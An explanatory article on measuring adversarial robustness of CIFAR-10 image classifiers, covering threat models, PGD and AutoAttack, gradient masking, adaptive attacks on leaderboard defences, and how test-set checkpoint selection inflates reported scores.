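# Adversarial robustness benchmarks on CIFAR-10 and the effect of early stopping on reported results

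## What a CIFAR-10 robustness score measures

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, that researchers commonly use to train and compare image classifiers. Each photograph shows an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed the dataset in 2009, originally to evaluate generative models. It is now also a standard test for defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong.

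Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists five training batches and one test batch of 10,000 images each, for a total of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The test batch has exactly 1,000 images of each class. CIFAR-10 has no official validation set, which is a separate group of images used to make choices about a model before scoring it on the test set. Researchers who want one have to take it from the training images, and they take different amounts. *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (2021) sets aside a random 1%, or 500 images, while Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) held out 1,000 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The step is easy to skip because it is optional and leaves fewer images for training.

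### What the attacker may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine-learning system produce wrong outputs. An attack searches for such inputs, and a defence is any method meant to make that search fail. A deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

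A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. Without one, nobody can test the claim, because an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. The usual goal on CIFAR-10 is untargeted: any wrong label counts as a success. (In a targeted attack the classifier has to output one particular wrong label, which is harder.)

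The limit on changes is the perturbation budget, written ε. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Write δ for the list of changes to those values. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \tfrac{8}{255} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le 0.5$$

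The ℓ∞ budget lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed these two numbers for its public CIFAR-10 leaderboards. Rice and colleagues use a slightly different ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.502. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the ℓ∞ budget as ε = 8 rather than 8/255 because it counts in the original steps.

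The two budgets permit different changes. An ℓ∞ attacker may shift all 3,072 values by 8 steps each, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the change evenly gets only about 2.3 steps per value, but may instead put the whole change into a single value and move it halfway across its range. A score under one budget therefore can't replace a score under the other. The size of the budget also matters within each type. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet dataset, and found that which of two defences looks more robust can change with ε or with the number of attack steps.

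Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier work. They are meant to keep the true label the same, so a cat is still a cat after every pixel value is changed by 8 steps. Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They still defend it, arguing that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands these changes may still fail under those conditions.

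The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute how its error changes with each colour value of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attacks into three kinds: the attacker may query the model for its output probabilities, query it for only the predicted class, or train a substitute model and try images that fool the substitute on the target.

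*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting for evaluating defences, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. An older argument for it is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to defences and note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not vice versa.

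### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

With the budget fixed, robust accuracy has an exact definition. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for image $x$, let $y$ be the correct class, and let $N$ be the number of test images. Then

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

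where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. An image scores a point only if no allowed change makes the network mislabel it. Making no change at all is also allowed, so an image that the network already gets wrong scores nothing, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. Many papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. On 10,000 test images, one image is worth a hundredth of a percentage point.

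Exact robust accuracy is hard to compute because the network must be correct for every allowed δ. Each of the 3,072 values in a photograph can take up to 17 whole-number settings (up to eight steps up or down, or unchanged), so the photograph has up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits and far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard for budgets of this type even when the network has a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

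So evaluators run an attack $A$, which proposes one altered image $A(x_i)$ for each original, and they count how many altered images the network still gets right. Dong and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f, A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(A(x_i)) = y_i \,\big]$$

The formula replaces "every δ" in the definition with the one δ that the attack found. A mislabeled altered image proves that the original is not robust, but a correct label is inconclusive because the attack may have missed a harmful change. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy over the same images, and a better attack can only bring the bound closer to the true value.

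Mądry and colleagues' results show how much a robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. The same network got 56.1% right under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step version of the seven-step attack. At least about 420 images that it classified correctly under the seven-step attack were misclassified under the twenty-step one. These results establish only that the network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

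Certified methods give a lower bound on robustness by proving that no allowed change can alter the prediction on a given image. Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because the proofs often severely underestimate robustness, especially for networks trained without the certification, and upper bounds from attacks are usually much closer to the true value. Below, "robust accuracy" for a particular network means its accuracy under a stated attack, which is an upper bound on its true robustness.

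### Training against the attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make a loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's prediction moves away from the correct label. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this procedure. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

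The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to an image that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice. For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. For training, they replaced each training image with its attacked version and updated the weights as usual.

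Every weight update changes which perturbation is worst, so this alternation does not obviously work. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a downhill direction for the outer problem. The theorem's assumptions do not hold here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The justification therefore relies partly on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

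The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training, but only 87.3% with adversarial training. The objective is an average over all images of the relevant kind, but training uses only 50,000 of them, so a falling loss on attacked training images does not guarantee better results on attacked test images.

### Which saved network gets the score

An epoch is one full pass through the training images. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. Training schedules usually reduce it during the run, which is called learning-rate decay. In the standard schedule of Rice and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 run lasts 200 epochs, and the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

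A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, typically one per epoch, so a 200-epoch run yields 200 different networks, and the researcher has to choose one to report. The choice tends to matter little in ordinary image classification, because test performance generally keeps improving until the end of training. In adversarial training, however, robust test accuracy often peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate and then declines, which is called robust overfitting. The choice of checkpoint can therefore change the reported score by several points.

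Early stopping, which means using a network from before the end of the planned training run, covers two procedures that *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. A researcher can train for all the planned epochs and then choose the checkpoint with the best value of some criterion. Or the researcher can halt the run once the criterion has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, and keep the best checkpoint so far. Halting saves computation but can miss a better network that might have appeared later. In non-adversarial training, including on CIFAR-10, Apicella and colleagues found that no single criterion was always best, and that a criterion that worked well for ranking a finished set of checkpoints could do worse when it also decided when to stop.

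Three reporting rules cover nearly all published CIFAR-10 results:

- The **final checkpoint** is the network at the end of the planned run. Rice and colleagues average the robust error over the last five epochs, which smooths out fluctuation from one epoch to the next.
- The **best-test checkpoint** is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Those same images then supply the reported score.
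- The **validation-selected checkpoint** is the one with the highest robust accuracy on images kept out of both training and test. The test images score only the network that this procedure has already chosen.

Papers do not always make clear which rule they use to choose a checkpoint, and the column heading "best" can refer to different rules. In Rice and colleagues' tables, it means the lowest robust error on the test set at any point in the run. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses "best" in one table for the checkpoint chosen on a held-out validation set. For the same run and attack, the best test score is always at least as high as the validation-selected one, because it is the maximum over all candidate checkpoints. Two papers with identical methods could therefore report different numbers under the same heading.

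Using a validation set to select a robust model also requires attacking the validation images, because accuracy on clean images does not measure robustness. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 to generate 1,024 adversarial validation images, and keeps the model that classifies the most of them correctly.

The objection to the best-test rule is an old one in machine learning. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, warns that a test set used to guide choices becomes an implicit part of training and is no longer an independent measure. Rice and colleagues similarly write that early stopping on test performance "leaks test set information". Whether the leak is large enough to matter on CIFAR-10 is an empirical question.

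### Two ways for a score to be too high

A reported score can exceed a network's real robustness because the attack was too weak, or because the researcher chose the checkpoint with the data that scored it. A little notation separates the two. For a network with weights θ, let $\hat{A}(\theta)$ be its accuracy under the chosen attack on the 10,000 test images, which is the number in the paper. Let $A(\theta)$ be its accuracy under the same attack on an endless supply of new images of the same kind, and let $R(\theta)$ now be its true robust accuracy on those new images. Then

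$$\hat{A}(\theta) - R(\theta) = \big[\hat{A}(\theta) - A(\theta)\big] + \big[A(\theta) - R(\theta)\big]$$

The second bracket is never negative. It is the attack's shortfall, which is the share of new images that the attack fails to break even though some allowed change would break them.

The first bracket is the luck of the particular 10,000 test images. It averages out to zero if the researcher chooses a checkpoint without using those images. But the highest of 200 test scores tends to come from a checkpoint that is lucky as well as good, so choosing it makes the average positive. This average excess is selection bias. Only this excess is an error, because an earlier checkpoint may really be more robust than the final one, in which case reporting it is legitimate. Selection bias may therefore explain only part of the gap between the best test score and the final score.

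The two errors need separate remedies. Re-evaluating published weights with a stronger attack reduces the overestimate caused by a weak one, but it doesn't remove the bias from selecting the checkpoint on test images. Selecting the checkpoint on held-out images removes that bias, but a weak attack can still produce a score far above the model's true robust accuracy.

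## Attacks with full access to the model

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image, written $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 3,072 colour values. A white-box attacker can compute it with one forward and one backward pass through the network, using backpropagation, which is also used in training. Most white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 use this gradient to change the image in a direction that increases the loss. They differ in how large each step is, how often they recompute the gradient, and which loss they use.

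### From one step to many

The simplest attack moves once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient. Each colour value goes up by the full budget if raising it increases the loss, and down by the full budget if lowering it does. When the loss is a linear function of the image, this increases the loss as much as an ℓ∞ budget allows, because the budget limits each value separately and changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

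Goodfellow and colleagues used the same linear approximation to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. If a linear unit has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and each input changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise is a poor attack even at the full budget, because the changes mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, they typically shift the output by only about 1.7 times one weight.

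A real network's loss is curved, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance from it. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. The attack starts from the original image or a random point within the budget.

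Under a budget of 8/255, an attack can change a colour value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. If the gradient is positive, FGSM moves the value to 108 in one step. PGD with steps of 2/255 gets there in four, through 102, 104 and 106, if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take the value to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient instead changes sign after the second step, PGD moves the value back from 104 to 102. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. If a random start puts the value at 92, PGD needs eight steps in the same direction to reach 108.

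For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length 0.5 whenever it is longer.

### Settings that make an attack weak

The evaluator must choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss for PGD. A poor choice of any of these raises the measured accuracy without changing the network.

Step size and step count limit how far an attack can move each colour value. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 move it by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit of ε = 8/255. A paper could truthfully report this attack as "20-step PGD with ε = 8/255" even though it left most of ε unused. Steps can also be too large. With a step of 16/255, every change in the gradient's sign moves the value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack cannot settle on anything in between.

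Running PGD for more steps does not make up for a bad step size. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the level reached by their own method, which changes the step size as it runs. They call the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength, and cite the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues on the same point.

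PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest one, so the evaluator can restart it from other random points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. How much this helps depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images and found many separate peaks of nearly equal height, with no outliers. On networks like theirs, a few restarts should find most of what PGD can find. Many restarts can also compensate for a simple attack. Croce and Hein cite a 2019 defence that Qin and colleagues originally tested with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The result of 52.81% was almost identical to AutoAttack's 52.84%, but the test allowed up to 36,000 steps per image.

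The choice of loss can do the most harm. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ that sum to one. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so both terms nearly disappear. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the result can round to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the colour value doesn't change.

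Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 makes it far more confident but changes neither its predictions nor its robustness. PGD on the cross-entropy loss may no longer work, however, because the gradient can become zero. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Croce and Hein restored the gradient by dividing the logits by a constant before attacking, and the measured accuracy fell sharply.

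Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness on several datasets, average accuracy under the fixed PGD setting that most often did best was 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the CW loss. The CW loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Switching to it lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while replacing fixed-step PGD with Croce and Hein's improved version lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss.

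### When the gradient is useless

A defence masks its gradients when it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The harmful changes still exist within the budget, but following the gradient does not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) looked for this effect in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the original papers' threat models.

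Some of the defences contained an operation with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of binary digits, so that with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change of 8/255, or about 0.03, usually leaves every digit the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues bypassed this problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

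Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%. In the same study, Mądry-style adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The training had used an attack developed alongside the encoding, and that attack was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

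Other defences used randomness. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of the network's internal units each time it classifies an image, so a gradient computed on one random draw may not suit the next. Its designers had tested it with only one gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

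A third group of defenses passed the image through a long chain of computation before classification, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit during backpropagation. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to remove adversarial changes from each image first, claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Its designers had dismissed an attack through the whole chain as too difficult and computationally demanding. BPDA avoided that difficulty and reduced accuracy to 9%.

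Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

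None of these should happen if the attack is working properly. For instance, a white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and use a black-box method, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. The thermometer-encoding paper's results contained this warning sign. Images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might be incomplete, but researchers soon began to assume that a defence with none of the signs did not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject that use of the list in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case of masking. Finding one of the signs is good evidence that an evaluation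 is wrong, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is right.

Croce and Hein call the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues the seminal attempt to improve evaluations, but report that researchers who tried to follow them could still measure robustness poorly. They attribute this to the lack of a procedure that worked without fresh tuning for each new defence.

### The white-box parts of AutoAttack

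Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the need to tune attack settings by hand. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Three are white-box attacks that take 100 steps per run, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores.

Two of the white-box parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, or 16/255 under the usual budget, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The early steps therefore explore the allowed range, and the later ones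 refine the best result. Each step also carries over part of the previous one, which smooths the path.

The first part of AutoAttack runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein built to withstand the rescaling problem, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

In this formula, $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

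Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the DLR loss by $c$, so the loss stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves it unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. For example, if the three largest logits are 6, 4 and 1, and the largest belongs to the correct class, the DLR loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. If the network multiplies its logits by 100, the loss is −200/500, which is still −0.4. The same rescaling can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss disappear. Before the rescaling, the correct class has a probability of about 88% if the other seven logits are far lower. Afterwards, the second class has a probability of around $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving no gradient.

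The CW loss also compares logits directly, but it grows with their scale, so extreme rescaling could in principle still cause problems. In Croce and Hein's comparison, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

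The denominator has to change because the old one would give a loss of exactly −1, whatever the attack did, when the target was the third-ranked class. AutoAttack runs once for each of nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. This can find many more adversarial examples than repeated untargeted runs. On a network trained with a 2019 defence called feature scattering, accuracy was 48.96% after five untargeted restarts and 37.29% after the nine targeted runs.

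The third white-box part, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, whereas APGD searches for any adversarial example inside the budget. The image counts as broken if the change FAB finds fits the budget. FAB treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and uses the gradients of the logits to estimate the smallest change that crosses it. AutoAttack runs the targeted version against the same nine classes. Checking every class boundary at once would also work on CIFAR-10, but would take too much memory on datasets with hundreds of classes.

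The white-box parts add up to 100 + 900 + 900 = 1,900 steps for an image that resists them all.

### Why an image must survive every attack

If a network classifies 100 clean images correctly, and attacks A and B each leave 60 of them correct, its accuracy against an attacker who may use either method can be lower than 60%. For example, if 20 of the images that survive A are misclassified under B, only 40 survive both attacks, and the accuracy is 40%. Depending on how many images survive both, it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

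AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. The scores of the separate attacks vary from network to network, and so does the drop in the score from combining them. Croce and Hein's results include the network of Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon's network with the vanishing gradients, and a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues. They also include bilateral adversarial training, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, and k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence that replaces part of the network with an operation that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer.

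| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
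| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the Mądry network, the three white-box attacks' results differ by at most half a percentage point, and combining all four attacks breaks only 24 more images than the best single attack. For bilateral adversarial training, the combination breaks 184 more. The network of Pang and colleagues appears almost unaffected by the attack using cross-entropy loss but has no robustness to the one using DLR loss. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB breaks no images and the black-box attack does best. A black-box attack outperforming white-box attacks is one of the five signs of masked gradients. Large differences between the attacks' results are a reason to distrust the final score, since a fifth attack might well break more images.

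### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack is the same for every model, so unlike an adaptive attack, it can't exploit how a particular defence works. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. They consider trying such an attack a necessary part of proposing any new defence.

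One example on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operator to an adversarially trained network to sparsify its internal features around their mean. Under AutoAttack, the underlying network scored 73.71% and the version with the operator scored 75.28%, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. Evaluators then ran both versions of APGD with BPDA, which replaces the operator's gradient with an approximation, and the score fell to 73.10%.

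The corrected number is 0.61 points below the score of the network without MeanSparse. A second MeanSparse entry shows a larger reversal. Its base network scored 71.07%, the version with the operator scored 72.08% under AutoAttack, and the attack with BPDA reduced that to 68.94%. These comparisons remove the evidence that the operator helps, because the gain under AutoAttack was smaller than the amount by which AutoAttack overestimated robustness. They do not prove that the operator makes a network less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds and may not be equally tight.

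Another entry on RobustBench adds a component based on differential equations to an existing network. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack. When evaluators also tried adversarial images made on the original network, accuracy dropped to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. An attacker who knows how the new model was built can attack it this way. For k-Winners-Take-All, one more run of APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

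For most adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the best known robust accuracy equals the AutoAttack score or is within a few hundredths of a point of it. Large drops below the AutoAttack score come mainly from defences that add an unusual component. The same fixed test is therefore more trustworthy for a network with an ordinary architecture than for one with a new operator.

### Shortened tests

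Running all of AutoAttack on 10,000 images takes a lot of computation for a large network, so some researchers run a reduced version. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a new final layer for existing robust networks on a single graphics card. Wang used a fixed random 25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, left out FAB, and reduced the attack from 100 steps to 40. Leaving out FAB and using 40 steps both followed the released code of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network is the 73.71% model that MeanSparse modified.

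Wang estimates that the shorter test gives scores about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. This roughly agrees with the results for four existing networks, which scored 74.1%, 71.3%, 67.7% and 58.0% under the shorter test and 73.71%, 70.69%, 67.73% and 57.61% on the leaderboard. Part of any such difference is due to chance. For a network with a robust accuracy near 74%, the score on a random quarter of the test set typically differs from the score on the full set by about 0.8 points.

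Wang reports gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points from the new layer, and argues that the shorter test does not affect the comparison because every model took it. This holds if the cuts weaken the attack equally on the old and new networks, which is doubtful. The new layer compares each image with class averages, some of which it computes from the network's own predictions on the current batch. A tiny change in the input can flip a prediction and make the averages jump. Wang acknowledges that this masks the gradient. FAB adds little on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it was the strongest single attack on bilateral adversarial training, whose cross-entropy score was badly misleading. Omitting FAB is therefore riskier when testing networks with the new layer than when testing the original networks.

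To deal with the masking, Wang built an adaptive attack that creates adversarial images on two substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and tests them on the real model. Wang then runs Square Attack, which needs no gradient, as a check. This is much better than running a standard attack alone, and it covers the weakness that the differential-equation defence had. It remains unclear how many images survive every attack, because the paper defines its final result as the minimum accuracy across the attacks, which is a weaker standard. In the example with two attacks, the minimum is 60%, but only 40% of images survive both.

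### What a failed attack can establish

A failed attack does not prove that a defence is robust, just as it does not prove that a single image cannot be attacked successfully. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence's designer has to show that no method of attack works, because one working method is enough to defeat the defence.

Mądry and colleagues found that many restarts of PGD ended at local maxima with similar loss, and conjectured that no attack relying only on the gradient of the loss would find much higher ones. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all such attacks. They conceded that there might be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find. The conjecture has held up well for their own network, whose accuracy was 44.75% under APGD on cross-entropy and less than one point lower under the rest of AutoAttack. But the accuracy of Pang and colleagues'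 network fell from 89.48% to zero when the attack used a different loss. The conjecture seems to describe networks with well-behaved gradients fairly well, but an evaluator cannot assume that a new defence has them.

Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on test data. If the designers change the defence in response to an attack, the old result no longer counts, and the changed defence needs a new adaptive attack. The same reasoning applies to a standard attack. If a team adjusts its defence until the AutoAttack score rises, the network may be more robust, or the changes may only take advantage of weaknesses in AutoAttack's four attacks.

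When a gradient attack fails, the network may be robust or its gradient may be useless, and the score can be the same in both cases. Running an attack that never uses the gradient can sometimes distinguish these cases, so a white-box evaluation needs a black-box attack even though a white-box attacker has more information.

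## Attacks that only query or imitate the model

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target network's gradient, so it must find adversarial changes another way. Transfer attacks use a substitute network. Score-based attacks use the target's score for every class, while label-only attacks, which many papers call "decision-based" or "hard-label", use only its predicted class. Each image sent to the target is a query. Papers on score-based and label-only attacks cap the number of queries for each original image, much as white-box papers fix the number of PGD steps.

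### Transfer from a substitute network

A public contest shows how much an attacker loses without the weights. In *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the organisers published the architecture and training code of an adversarially trained network but kept its weights and random seed secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. The organisers ranked the attacks by the secret network's accuracy on these images.

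The strongest black-box entry ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a public network that the organisers had also trained adversarially, and the secret network classified 63.39% of the resulting images correctly. FGSM with the CW loss left 67.25% correct when it used the same public network as a substitute, and 85.23%, 18 points more, when it used a substitute with ordinary training.

In December 2017 the organisers released the secret weights and opened a white-box leaderboard for the same network. Twenty steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and ten restarts reduced it to 45.21%. By late August 2018 the best entry had reduced it to 44.71%. The network therefore classified at least 1,868 test images correctly under the best transfer attack but not under the best white-box attack. Part of this gap may be due to a lack of competition, since all four entries on the black-box leaderboard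 were the organisers' own.

Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks and networks trained against stronger attacks resisted transfer attacks better. The choice of substitute, the network on which the attack images are made, also matters because a small change to an image is often enough to fool a fragile network but not a robust target. Dong, Fu and colleagues therefore used a robust substitute in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, the published version of their 2019 study. They attacked seven CIFAR-10 models with images made on a network trained with TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training. To attack the TRADES network itself, they made the images on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

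### Access to the output scores

An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and recording how the scores change. Testing each colour value in both directions takes 6,144 queries per gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. Methods such as NES and SPSA use fewer queries by changing all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results. But if a defence has masked its gradient, an accurate estimate may be as useless to the attacker as the gradient itself.

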